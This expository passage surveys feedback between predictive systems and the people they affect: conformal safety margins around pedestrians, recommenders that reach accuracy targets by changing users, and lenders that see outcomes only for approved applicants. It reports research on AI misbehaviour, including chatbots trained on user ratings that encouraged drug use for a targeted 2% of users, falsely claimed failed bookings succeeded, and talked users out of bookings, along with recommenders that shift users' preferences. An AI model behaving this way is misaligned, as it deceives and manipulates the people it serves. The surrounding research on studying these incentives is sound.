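The guarantee depends on β being large enough, and β describes how people react to cars. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from five constants. Each one limits how strongly the next position of the car or the pedestrian responds to something at the current step:

- Lxu and Lxx limit the response of the car's next position to its command and to its current position.
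- Lyu, Lyx and Lyy limit the response of the pedestrian's next position to the car's command, to the car's position and to the pedestrian's own position.

Over a run of T steps, the effects accumulate to

A = Lxu(1 + Lxx + Lxx² + … + Lxx^(T−1)),

β = (Lyx·A + Lyu)(1 + Lyy + Lyy² + … + Lyy^(T−1)).

A is the farthest the car's position can shift when its command changes by one unit throughout the run. The formula for β allows for this shift to affect the pedestrian at every step and for each effect to grow over the remaining steps.

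The formula can give very large values, as it does in the paper's simulation. Each run lasts five seconds, in 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, so changing the car's commanded velocity by 1 metre per second can shift the car by A = 5 metres. The pedestrian walks at half a metre per second, and the car repels them with a strength that falls with distance. If the two stay at least 0.8 metres apart, as required for safety, Lyx is about 0.076 and Lyy about 1.076. Compounded over 50 steps, these give a β of about 190, which means the bound allows a change of 1 metre per second in the car's velocity to move the pedestrian by 190 metres. The true effect is far smaller, because the repulsion never exceeds 1 metre per second and so can't move the pedestrian more than 5 metres in a run.

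With a β this large, κ can't be below 1. Where the tube constrains the car, one more metre of radius forces the car to be a metre further away at some moment. It has at most five seconds to get there, so its velocity must change by at least 0.2 metres per second, and κ is at least 190 × 0.2 = 38. The worst-case formula therefore can't give a usable κ in this simulation. The method allows β to be estimated from data instead, but the safety guarantee is then only as good as the estimate, and an estimate based on the plans tried so far may miss a stronger reaction to an untried plan.

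The method also needs a safe starting radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that a large enough radius is usually safe, since it can allow for any plan the car might follow. In the simulation, 5 metres plus an allowance for random movement would be enough. But the planner may find no route with a radius that large, and the guarantee for a new episode applies only if it finds one that avoids the whole tube.

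### Results with simulated pedestrians and drones

In the pedestrian simulation, the predictor modelled the pedestrian as walking straight on, with no repulsion. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues started from the largest allowed radius and aimed for 90% coverage. The radius shrank and settled near 0.78 metres, the car's cost fell, and the pedestrian stayed within the tube at the target rate throughout. Searching for the radius and calculating it with the formula gave the same final value.

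A version without the widening step used each episode's calibrated radius in the next episode. In the early episodes, its tube almost never contained the pedestrian. A car with a wide margin stays far away and causes little repulsion, so the calibrated radius is too small for the closer route that follows. Coverage recovered later, once the radius had stopped changing much. Two other versions calibrated only once and kept a radius of about 0.54 metres. Their coverage also fell to nearly zero, although the smaller tube let the car reach a lower cost.

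These figures measure how often the pedestrian stayed in the tube, but a pedestrian who left it was not necessarily hit. Pedestrians in this simulation move away from the car, so some of those who left the tube were moving out of danger. By the end of a run, random movement has a standard deviation of only 11 centimetres in each direction, so much of the final 0.78-metre radius reflects pedestrians getting out of the car's way. The safety measure requires a separation of 0.8 metres, regardless of who moved to create it. The car's objective includes only its distance from the goal and its control effort, so the car is not penalized for making the pedestrian move, just as the robot is not penalized for making the crowd back away.

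Another test put one drone among five others in a flight simulator, with 200 runs per episode. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and the drone's score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. This test is weaker evidence about feedback, because no version of the procedure had any collisions, including those without the widening step. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions among similar drones, so a change in one drone's plan hardly affected them. The test also used κ = 0.6, which is low enough for the safety guarantee but above the limit of 1/3 for convergence, so the theorem doesn't explain why the radius settled.

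Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues published the work in June 2026 and say that, to their knowledge, its guarantees are the first valid ones for interactive settings of this kind. The agents in both simulated test environments react according to formulas or trained policies, while the Stanford video shows real people who can't respond to the robot. Neither the simulations nor the video shows how far a real pedestrian moves when a car changes its plan, which is the quantity β has to bound.

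### Repeating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, tackle the same circularity without a bound on the reaction. They call the change in other agents' behaviour an "endogenous distribution shift", because the system's own controller causes it. Their robot starts with no margin, records its encounters with other agents, calibrates a margin for each of ten steps ahead, and drives again with the updated margins. To avoid sudden jumps, each update moves the old margin only part of the way, for example 80%, toward the newly calibrated one. The process repeats until the margins almost stop changing.

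The aim is to reach a fixed point, where calibrating on the encounters produced by driving with the current margins gives the same margins again. Binny and Dixit adapt this idea from performative prediction, the theory behind the retrained credit models in a later section. At the fixed point the data stop shifting, so the calibration data match the conditions in which the robot operates and the ordinary conformal guarantee applies.

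The proof of convergence uses two constants. One limits how much the margins change when the distribution of encounters changes, and the other limits how much the distribution changes when the margins do. If their product is below 1, the process is a contraction, meaning each round brings any two starting points closer together. With a product of 0.5 and no smoothing, two margins that start a metre apart are about 6 centimetres apart after four rounds.

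This condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. Binny and Dixit measure the change in the distribution by the average distance outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other, and they argue that the first constant is at most 1 under mild assumptions. But a percentile can move much further than this average distance. If prediction errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, the 90th percentile is 90 centimetres. Raising every error between 89 and 91 centimetres to 91 increases the average error by 0.2 millimetres but the 90th percentile by a centimetre, which is 50 times as much. Each halving of the band's width doubles this ratio, so no single constant covers all distributions. The proof therefore needs more regular reactions, such as ones that shift all the errors together.

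The simulations used either two or three vehicles that forecast each other's movements and steered to avoid collisions. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred. Binny and Dixit compared a single calibration on 1,000 recorded runs with four rounds of calibration on 250 runs each. In one of their two iterative versions, they also retrained the forecasting model each round.

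With two vehicles, the single calibration made the robot too cautious. Only 0.3% of forecasts fell outside its margins, although the target allowed 15%, and some runs ended in a deadlock. The robot had no collisions and succeeded in 90.5% of 200 test runs. Four rounds with retraining raised success to 97.0% by reducing deadlocks, but the robot collided in three runs (1.5%).

With three vehicles, all using margins, the single calibration erred in the other direction. The forecasts fell outside the margins 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%, and the success rate was 88.5%. Recalibrating without retraining cut the misses to 11.0%, but success slipped to 87.5%. With retraining as well, misses fell to 7.1%, collisions disappeared and success rose to 97.0%. The rise from 88.5% to 97.0% is 8.5 percentage points, or 9.6% in relative terms, which matches the improvement of "up to 9.6%" in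 the paper's abstract. The retrained forecasts clearly contributed to this gain.

In the three-vehicle runs without retraining, the margins seemed to have settled by the fourth round. They began to change again when Binny and Dixit let the process continue, which led the two to conclude that the fixed point is unstable. A contraction can't have an unstable fixed point, so the convergence condition probably fails in this simulation, unless random variation between batches of 250 runs caused the change.

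Some related methods work on the forecast itself. Wang et al. (2026) predict the pedestrian's path from the car's planned commands, so the forecast includes the expected reaction, and add an error bound for the remaining shift. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* describes a planner that detects when another agent's behaviour departs from the training data and then uses a version of conformal prediction that allows for such shifts. A better forecast leaves less error for the margin to cover, but the engineer still needs data on how people respond to plans.

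### Guarantees for one episode and for the long run

The two iterative methods differ most in what they guarantee before the margin settles. Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies at the fixed point, and their results show that the collision rate can rise before then. With two vehicles and no retraining, the rate was 42.5% with no margin, 0% after one round, 6.5% after two and 0.5% after four. A real fleet with these results would have become more dangerous between the first and second rounds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that an earlier iterative method for crowds is likewise safe only after convergence, which may never happen.

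Their own guarantee covers every episode from the start. Given a valid β and a feasible plan, each run in the next episode is safe with probability at least 90%, provided the calibration sample was not one of the unlucky 5%. This still allows about 100 unsafe runs in an episode of 1,000, far too many for a real road, so a practical version would need a much smaller failure rate and more data. Each calibration has at least a 95% chance of succeeding, but over 20 episodes the allowed 5% chances of failure sum to 100%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that all 20 succeed together.

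Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list time-averaged guarantees among the "undesirable" features of existing methods, without arguing the point at length. The reason is clear in their own setting, where an average failure rate of 10% over 20 episodes of 1,000 crossings is compatible with two episodes in which every crossing is unsafe and 18 in which none is. Feedback could easily produce such a sequence if safe crossings led the car to adopt a bolder plan and pedestrians reacted badly to it. The guarantee for each episode rules this out, because the engineer has to allow for pedestrians' reaction to a new plan before the car drives it.

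In return, the method needs much more information. The long-run bound requires only a safe setting and assumes nothing else about how people behave, so it would hold even if pedestrians learned from each crossing and changed their habits. Both iterative methods assume that pedestrians respond only to the current plan and that repeated runs under it are independent. If local residents learned that the car always gives way and began to step out in front of it, β would no longer cover the change between episodes, and a settled margin would start to move again.

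## A recommender that meets its target by making its users easier to predict

A news site recommends one article to each visitor. Its loss is 0 if the visitor clicks on it and 1 if not. Some visitors have settled habits, and they always click on the article the site picks. Others read widely and click only half the time, so the site's average loss on them is 0.5. If a share p of visits comes from these hard-to-predict readers, the overall average loss is 0.5p, and the site meets a target of 0.05 when p is at most 10%.

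Suppose p starts at 40%, which gives an average loss of 0.2. To reach the target through better predictions, the site would have to cut its error rate on hard visitors from 50% to 12.5%. The long-run bound would hold then, but it would also hold if the site reached the target without predicting anyone better. For example, if 34 of every 40 hard visitors stopped coming and all 60 easy ones stayed, only 6 of the remaining 66 would be hard. If 30 of the 40 developed settled habits instead, 10 visitors in 100 would be hard.

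Real users differ in how predictable they are. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) groups users by how often they choose items few others choose, and those who rarely do so tend to be more predictable. This compares different people, so it doesn't show that steering someone towards popular items would make that person more predictable.

### Easy cases and the order of losses

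Easy cases also allow a run of failures later, as the 800 loss-free rounds did in the earlier example. With ε = 0.05, 950 loss-free easy visits raise λ by 47.5η, and 50 consecutive rounds of full loss then return it to its starting value. The average loss over the 1,000 rounds is exactly 0.05, but all the harm occurs in the last 50.

If the same 50 losses had come once every 20 rounds, the average would have been the same, but λ would never have risen more than 0.95η above its starting value. The identity for the average loss depends only on the first and last values of λ, so it gives the same result for both histories.

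A cap on λ shortens the bad stretch. Suppose the designer caps λ at 9.5η above its starting value. It reaches the cap after 190 loss-free rounds, and the other 760 don't raise it further. Ten full losses then return λ to its starting value, and the average loss by then is 10/960, or about 0.01.

The bound of Lekeufack and colleagues survives this change. A cap only removes increases in λ, so adding up the updates now gives

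average loss ≤ ε + (λ(1) − λ(t+1))/(ηt),

and λ has the same floor as before, provided the cap is no lower than the safe setting s. The same sum also works for any block of n rounds, wherever λ stands when the block begins. If λmax is the cap, then

total loss in the block ≤ nε + (λmax − s)/η + K.

With the safe setting at the starting value and K = 1, a cap of 9.5η allows at most 11 full losses in a row. Without a cap, the limit on a block depends on how high λ has risen.

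The drawback is that the system may be more cautious than it has to be and end up with an average loss well below its target. A cap also doesn't control who visits the site, so visitors who are hard to predict could still leave while λ stayed below the cap.

### A controller, a planner and a learner

The control parameter λ can make cases easier as a side effect. Suppose the site shows each visitor a list of articles and records a loss if the article they wanted isn't on it. A higher λ makes the list shorter, and the safe setting shows the full catalogue.

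On the first day, 60 of 100 visitors are easy to predict and always find their article on a short list. The other 40 miss theirs half the time, and half of those who miss never come back. The step size is 0.005, and the list gets longer only once λ has fallen by 1.

The first day brings 20 misses, 15 more than the target allows, so λ falls by 0.075. By then 10 hard visitors have left for good, and a quarter of the rest leave each day. After seven days only about five of the 40 remain, and the daily loss is about 4%, which is below the target. λ has fallen by only 0.21, so the list never got longer, and the rule now starts to raise λ again. The loss fell because hard visitors left faster than the rule lowered λ, though nothing in the rule favours losing them. With a step size of 0.1, the list would have become longer during the first day.

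A planner that maximizes reward under an average-loss constraint can sometimes earn more by changing its users. Suppose a short list earns the site 2 per visit, and a long list earns 1 but never misses. If 40 of every 100 visitors are hard, the planner can use short lists for all 60 easy visitors and 10 of the hard ones without exceeding an average loss of 0.05, earning 170 in total. If 30 of the hard visitors developed settled habits, it could use short lists for everyone and earn 200. If changing their habits cost 3,000, the site would recover that cost after 10,000 visits.

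Without the loss constraint, the planner would use short lists for everyone from the start and earn 200 with any mix of visitors. So in this example, the constraint creates the planner's incentive to change the visitors.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for planners without a loss constraint. In the theorem, a user has one of two sets of preferences, and the planner can permanently switch the user from the first to the second. The user's current preferences determine the reward. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, every optimal plan includes the switch once the planning horizon is long enough.

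In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He hates the first one, which lowers the system's total reward by 100, but it changes his preferences, and each later one adds 100. The system recovers the loss at the second step and has a net gain from the third.

A shorter horizon would remove this incentive, but it can create others. A system that looks only one step ahead would choose clickbait, which raises engagement now but erodes trust later, whereas a system that plans further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that all of them either lead to unwanted influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

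### Training that rewards changing the users

Some learners are meant only to predict well, but their training also rewards them for changing what they have to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted.

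In two small tests, a learner could do better either as intended or by changing its future inputs. In one, it predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make the next round easier.

The other test is a game in which the learner's reward depends on its current move and its previous one. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts a full point from the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect. A learner that cooperates is exploiting its effect on the future, which the test is meant to detect.

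Learners with ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Many failed after population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and varies the copies' settings. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying. The loss function was the same, but the copying step favoured learners whose earlier behaviour had made the current round easier.

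Failures occurred even with copying after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so its current reward tends to be higher. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, showed a similar effect without a population. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

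Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing someone an article increased their interest in that type, and the more a user liked the top article, the more likely users of the same type were to return. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, each with 20 recommenders. In the trials with this training, the copying step selected recommenders for accuracy every ten rounds.

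This selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change both faster and more overall. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it, while below 60% they caused less. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred rounds. The simulation shows that selecting for accuracy can amplify existing drift, but it isn't evidence that real recommenders change their users, because the drift was built in.

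Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes its users easier to predict moves to another copy before it can benefit, and a different learner benefits instead. In the small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, except in a population of ten with copying after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

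Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the user populations in different copies become different from each other, so a recommender that has adapted to one population may do badly with the next.

### Changing what users want

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied changes within individual users. Their simulated users' preferences could move around a circle, and choices were more predictable near two points on it. They compared a myopic recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. The long-term recommender pushed users far from their initial preferences and concentrated them in one region. The myopic one did the same to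 a lesser degree.

They scored each recommender's choices by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained versions on an objective that included all three scores, which penalized shifting users' preferences away from the last two.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
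|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender scored highest on the preferences it had helped to shape, but slightly below zero on the preferences users started with. The penalty corrected this but reduced ordinary engagement by 30%.

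The last column is a counterfactual comparison, which nobody can observe directly on a real site. Carroll and colleagues estimated it with a model of user behaviour trained on past choices. The estimates were too favourable to the unpenalized long-term recommender, scoring it 1.28 by initial preferences instead of −0.08, but they still ranked it below the penalized version. The simulation shows that such steering is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on the incentive.

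Language models can learn similar behaviour from user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, some users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

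Harm to a group this small can go unnoticed in an average. A chatbot that completely failed 2% of its users and served the rest perfectly would have an average loss of 0.02, within a target of 0.05. If the loss were calculated from user ratings, it would be even lower, because the people the chatbot harmed gave it good ratings.

Another of their chatbots learned to avoid difficult cases. It had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error, and users gave it poor ratings when it admitted the failure. After ordinary training on the ratings, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, so they had no failed booking to complain about. For example, it raised doubts about the weather at their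 destination.

### The dark-room objection

Philosophers and neuroscientists have debated a similar problem with the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain in which living things act to minimize surprise, meaning how improbable their sensory input is. Critics object that the best way to do this would be to sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes and disputes a passage in which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes this argument.

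Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed the objection in 2012. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* sets out the usual reply, that surprise depends on what the creature expects given its own model of the world. The entropy H[S] measures how unpredictable the input S is in itself, while H[S|m] measures surprise relative to a model m.

Suppose a person's model gives constant darkness a probability of one in 1,000 and gives eight everyday scenes a little under one in eight each. In a dark room the input never varies, so its entropy is 0 bits. But under the person's model, each moment of darkness carries about 10 bits of surprise and an everyday scene carries about 3, so the person minimizes surprise by leaving the room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about prior preferences, and adds that a bat might expect to be in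 the dark.

According to a later reply, agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding something useful outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that, by the same reasoning, an agent that sought out the room would be optimistic about sitting in the dark.

The reply based on the creature's model works only if some of the creature's expectations resist change. If a person came to expect darkness after enough time in the room, staying there would no longer be surprising. A recommender that retrains on its current users has this problem because its predictions adjust to however those users have changed. Its loss also includes no standard for how varied their interests should be. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues added in 2022 supplies one by comparing users' preferences with the ones they started with and the ones they would have developed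 under random recommendations.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Companies now train deployed systems on users' reactions, so the conditions in these simulations exist in practice. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning on live user feedback. In online tests, this training raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on rewards predicted by a model. Neither figure shows whether the recommender met users' existing tastes better or changed them.

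Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did something similar with Meta's chatbot. Users can react to a reply with a heart, and about one message in 1,000 receives one. They trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a moderate weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and a higher weight by 28%.

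The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and too much weight on hearts led it to add repetitive affectionate goodbyes. Users often give hearts when they end a conversation warmly, so a chatbot that says goodbye more often may create more occasions for users to give them. This would change the mix of cases within a conversation, but it doesn't show that users' preferences changed.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) explains why its production chat models weren't trained directly on predictions of user reactions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model that predicts reactions could therefore score a reply by recognizing the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply's quality. A chatbot trained on those scores could presumably raise them by steering people towards the kinds of conversation that score well,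 though the paper doesn't report that this happened.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomized field experiment that gives more direct evidence of feedback between a recommender and its users. A platform's temporary campaign to promote social good changed what people did on the site. The recommender learned from the new behaviour and changed what it showed them, and their engagement stayed different after the campaign ended. The recommender's adaptation appears to be one cause, in addition to the campaign's own persuasive effect. But the campaign started the change, and the recommender may have discovered interests that people already had.

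The largest experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), compared two groups among 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the existing recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during that time. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the least popular. This counts against the idea that better recommenders push everyone towards the same few hits, which would be one way to make users easier to predict.

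Greater variety across the service doesn't rule out narrowing within each person's viewing. If one subscriber watched only Korean dramas and another only cookery shows, viewing across the service could become more varied while each of them became easier to predict. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix during the project, measured what people watched, not how their tastes changed. Both groups used a recommender throughout, so the comparison can't show how their tastes would have developed without one. A later section describes experiments that could separate changes in taste from better predictions.

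## A screener that sees outcomes only for the people it accepts

The news site could see whether every visitor clicked. A lender eventually learns whether the applicants it accepts repay their loans, but it never learns whether those it refuses would have repaid. Judges who decide on bail and employers who choose whom to interview have the same gap in their records.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans each year, and 800 of them would repay. The bank records a loss of 1 for each loan that defaults and 0 for everything else. After the first year, it tightens its rules.

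| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 600 | 300 |
| Loans in default | 100 | 20 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 200 | 500 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 100 | 180 |
| Recorded loss per application | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 520 |

The recorded loss falls by four-fifths while the number of wrong decisions rises by almost three-quarters. If the bank refused everyone, its recorded loss would be 0 and it would make 800 wrong decisions. The bank can therefore meet any target on bad loans while making many wrong decisions, and it can't discover this from its own records because they don't show which refusals were wrong.

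### Selective labels

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized this gap in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Data have selective labels when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts, Begg and Greenes described a closely related problem in medicine, "verification bias," in 1983. It arises when only some patients receive the definitive test and researchers use those patients to judge a diagnostic method.

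Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants with the same record, and 6 of the 60 fail to return to court. The failure rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 6%, if all 40 detained defendants would have returned, to 46%, if none would have. Treating the 40 as similar to the 60 gives 10%, but the judge may have detained them because of something that isn't in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

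*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial answers when judges see more than the algorithm does. It gets exact answers by assuming that released and detained defendants with the same record are alike, and that every kind of defendant has a real chance of release. The second assumption rarely holds, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because people whom decision-makers find easy to refuse never appear in the labelled data.

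### How the update stalls or drifts

Let the control parameter λ be the highest predicted risk of default that the bank accepts, with a target ε of 0.1 and a step size η of 0.05. The effect of the update depends on how the bank treats refusals.

If the bank counts a refusal as a loss of 0, it knows the loss in every round. Refusing everyone is then a safe setting, so the long-run bound on bad loans holds for any sequence of applicants. The rule doesn't stay at that setting, because each refusal raises λ by 0.005, even when the bank has learned nothing. If λ is 0.3 and the next 100 applicants all have a predicted risk above 80%, the bank refuses them all and λ rises to 0.8. The bank will then lend to someone with a predicted risk of 75%.

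If the bank instead updates λ only after it sees an outcome, λ can stall. Seven defaults in a row during a recession would lower λ from 0.3 to −0.015. No applicant has a negative risk, so the bank refuses everyone, sees no further outcomes and never changes λ again, even after the economy recovers. The bound doesn't help here, because it covers only rounds with an outcome and no more occur.

The bank could also define the loss to include wrong refusals. It would then not know its loss when it refuses someone, and it might have no safe setting. In the example, refusing everyone is wrong 80% of the time and accepting everyone is wrong 20% of the time, so neither meets the target of 10%. A threshold in between might meet it if the predictions are good enough, but this isn't guaranteed, so the long-run bound may not apply.

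### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced a learning theory model that counts both kinds of mistake. A journal version, *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000), followed. In the model, a learner inspects apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

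The main result starts from an algorithm designed for full feedback, which tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, report, Helmbold and colleagues converted any such algorithm into one that needs only the tasted apples and makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes on average over T apples.

Suppose the learner follows the full-feedback algorithm but, with probability p, tastes each apple the algorithm would discard. The extra tasting adds at most pT mistakes on average. Each time the algorithm wrongly discards good apples, it discards about 1/p of them before a random taste reveals the error, so M₋ such errors lead to about M₋/p mistakes. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which gives 2√(T·M₋). With 10,000 apples, M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it would otherwise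 discard, and the bound is 10 + 400 = 410 mistakes, compared with 14 under full feedback.

Some tasks are harder than others under this kind of feedback. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of apple and only one kind is rotten. The learner can taste everything and remember the bad kind, so it makes at most one mistake. If only one kind is good, the learner has to keep tasting rotten apples to find it, and Raman and colleagues' results imply that its mistakes grow like √T. With full feedback, it makes at most one mistake in either case. By analogy, a bank whose applicants nearly all repay can learn by lending and lose little money, while a bank whose applicants nearly all default has to lose money on bad loans to find the exceptions.

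Raman and colleagues prove that when the labels are noisy, so that no available rule is always right, the best achievable regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T). L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a deterministic learner with full feedback and noiseless labels. Like the earlier forms of regret, this one leaves out any change in applicants that earlier refusals cause.

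*Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that a learner can decide without randomness and still make at most on the order of √(LT log T) mistakes, provided some available rule is always right. Choosing the order of cases, as a bank might with a stack of n applications, can reduce mistakes further. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that mistakes then grow no faster than log n for some tasks, though for others they still grow roughly like √n or n.

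### Accepting a few applicants at random

A bank can apply the same idea by lending to a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse. In its second year it turned down 680 applicants. If it had accepted each of them with probability 5%, it would have made about 34 extra loans, with about 25 repaid and 9 in default. Each of these borrowers stands for 20 applicants, so the bank would estimate that about 25 × 20 = 500 of the 680 would have repaid.

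Random acceptance satisfies both assumptions behind the exact answers above. Chance alone decides which of these applicants get a loan, so hidden reasons can't bias the comparison, and everyone has some chance of acceptance.

But the estimate is noisy. It is typically off by about 100 people when the chance of random acceptance is 5%, and by about 220 when the chance is 1%. The noise also weakens the long-run bound if the bank uses the reweighted losses to update λ. At 5%, each wrong refusal the bank discovers counts as a loss of 20, so λ can move about 20 times as far in one step. And the reweighted loss matches the true loss only on average over the random draws.

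Gathering this information through random acceptance also causes harm. If a default costs the bank 10,000 and a repaid loan earns it 500, the 34 extra loans cost it about 77,500. The nine borrowers who default may be left with debts and a damaged credit record, while 25 creditworthy people get loans they would otherwise have been denied. With bail, the harm can fall on the victim of a crime, who had no say in the experiment. A court would probably exclude the most dangerous defendants from random release, and it would then learn nothing about them. Without any random acceptance, the bank rejects the 500 creditworthy applicants because it doesn't know they would repay, and its accounts don't show the harm to them.

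A screener can reduce the loss it takes on to learn by accepting the people it can learn the most from. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* describes an algorithm that measures how uncertain each prediction is and weighs the value of learning more against the loss from a bad acceptance. If the screener also reweights the outcomes it sees, it then has to record each person's chance of acceptance.

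### Prediction sets with partial feedback

Conformal methods face a milder version of the problem under semi-bandit feedback, where a person can confirm the right answer only if it is on the method's list. For example, someone searching for a document can point to it among the results or report that it isn't there.

*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) explains why a system can't ignore the cases where its list omits the correct answer. Suppose the scores of correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system lists every answer that scores above 0.1, which gives 90% coverage. If it recalibrates using only the correct answers it saw, their scores run from 0.1 to 1, so the new cutoff, their 10th percentile, is 0.19 and coverage falls to 81%. A second recalibration lowers coverage to about 73%.

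Their method records each miss as if its score had been exactly at the threshold. A tenth of the recorded scores are then at 0.1, and the 10th percentile stays where it is. To allow for sampling error, the method also adds a margin of √(log T / t) to its estimate of the miss rate, and it never lowers the threshold after raising it.

If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − 2/T, the method covers the correct answer at the target rate in all T rounds. Its regret relative to the ideal threshold grows no faster than √(T log T). But with 10,000 rounds and a 90% coverage target, the margin exceeds the allowed miss rate of 10% until round 921, so the system has to list every possible answer until then.

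Ge and colleagues tested the method with these settings on image classification, document retrieval and minimum prices in simulated auctions. It reached the target coverage and had the lowest regret in all three. Gibbs and Candès's adaptive rule fell short of the target in all three when it learned its thresholds only from the answers it saw. This need not contradict the rule's bound, which allows an error of nine percentage points after 10,000 rounds with a step size of 0.001. The regret comparison favoured caution because it penalized coverage below the target 100 times as heavily as coverage above it.

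*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* drops the assumption that draws are independent. Its algorithm chooses at random among K candidate thresholds, favouring those that have done well so far. If the chosen threshold's list contains the correct answer, the algorithm receives that answer and can calculate how every threshold would have done. If the list misses it, the feedback shows only that any shorter list would have missed it too, so the algorithm gives the longer lists an assumed score.

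The main theorem bounds how far the miss rate can exceed its target by terms of order √(K log K / T), plus a remainder. The paper defines this remainder to include the excess miss rate itself, so the inequality doesn't prove that the excess shrinks, and the paper relies on experiments for evidence that it does.

Low regret still limits misses, but for a simpler reason. With a target miss rate of 15%, the loss is about 0.28 for a hit and 0.87 for a miss, plus a small adjustment for the size of the list. This adjustment has to shrink as the run gets longer. Listing everything never misses, so each miss adds about 0.6 to the regret against that option. An algorithm with low regret must therefore miss rarely, but over a long enough run this pushes it towards listing everything.

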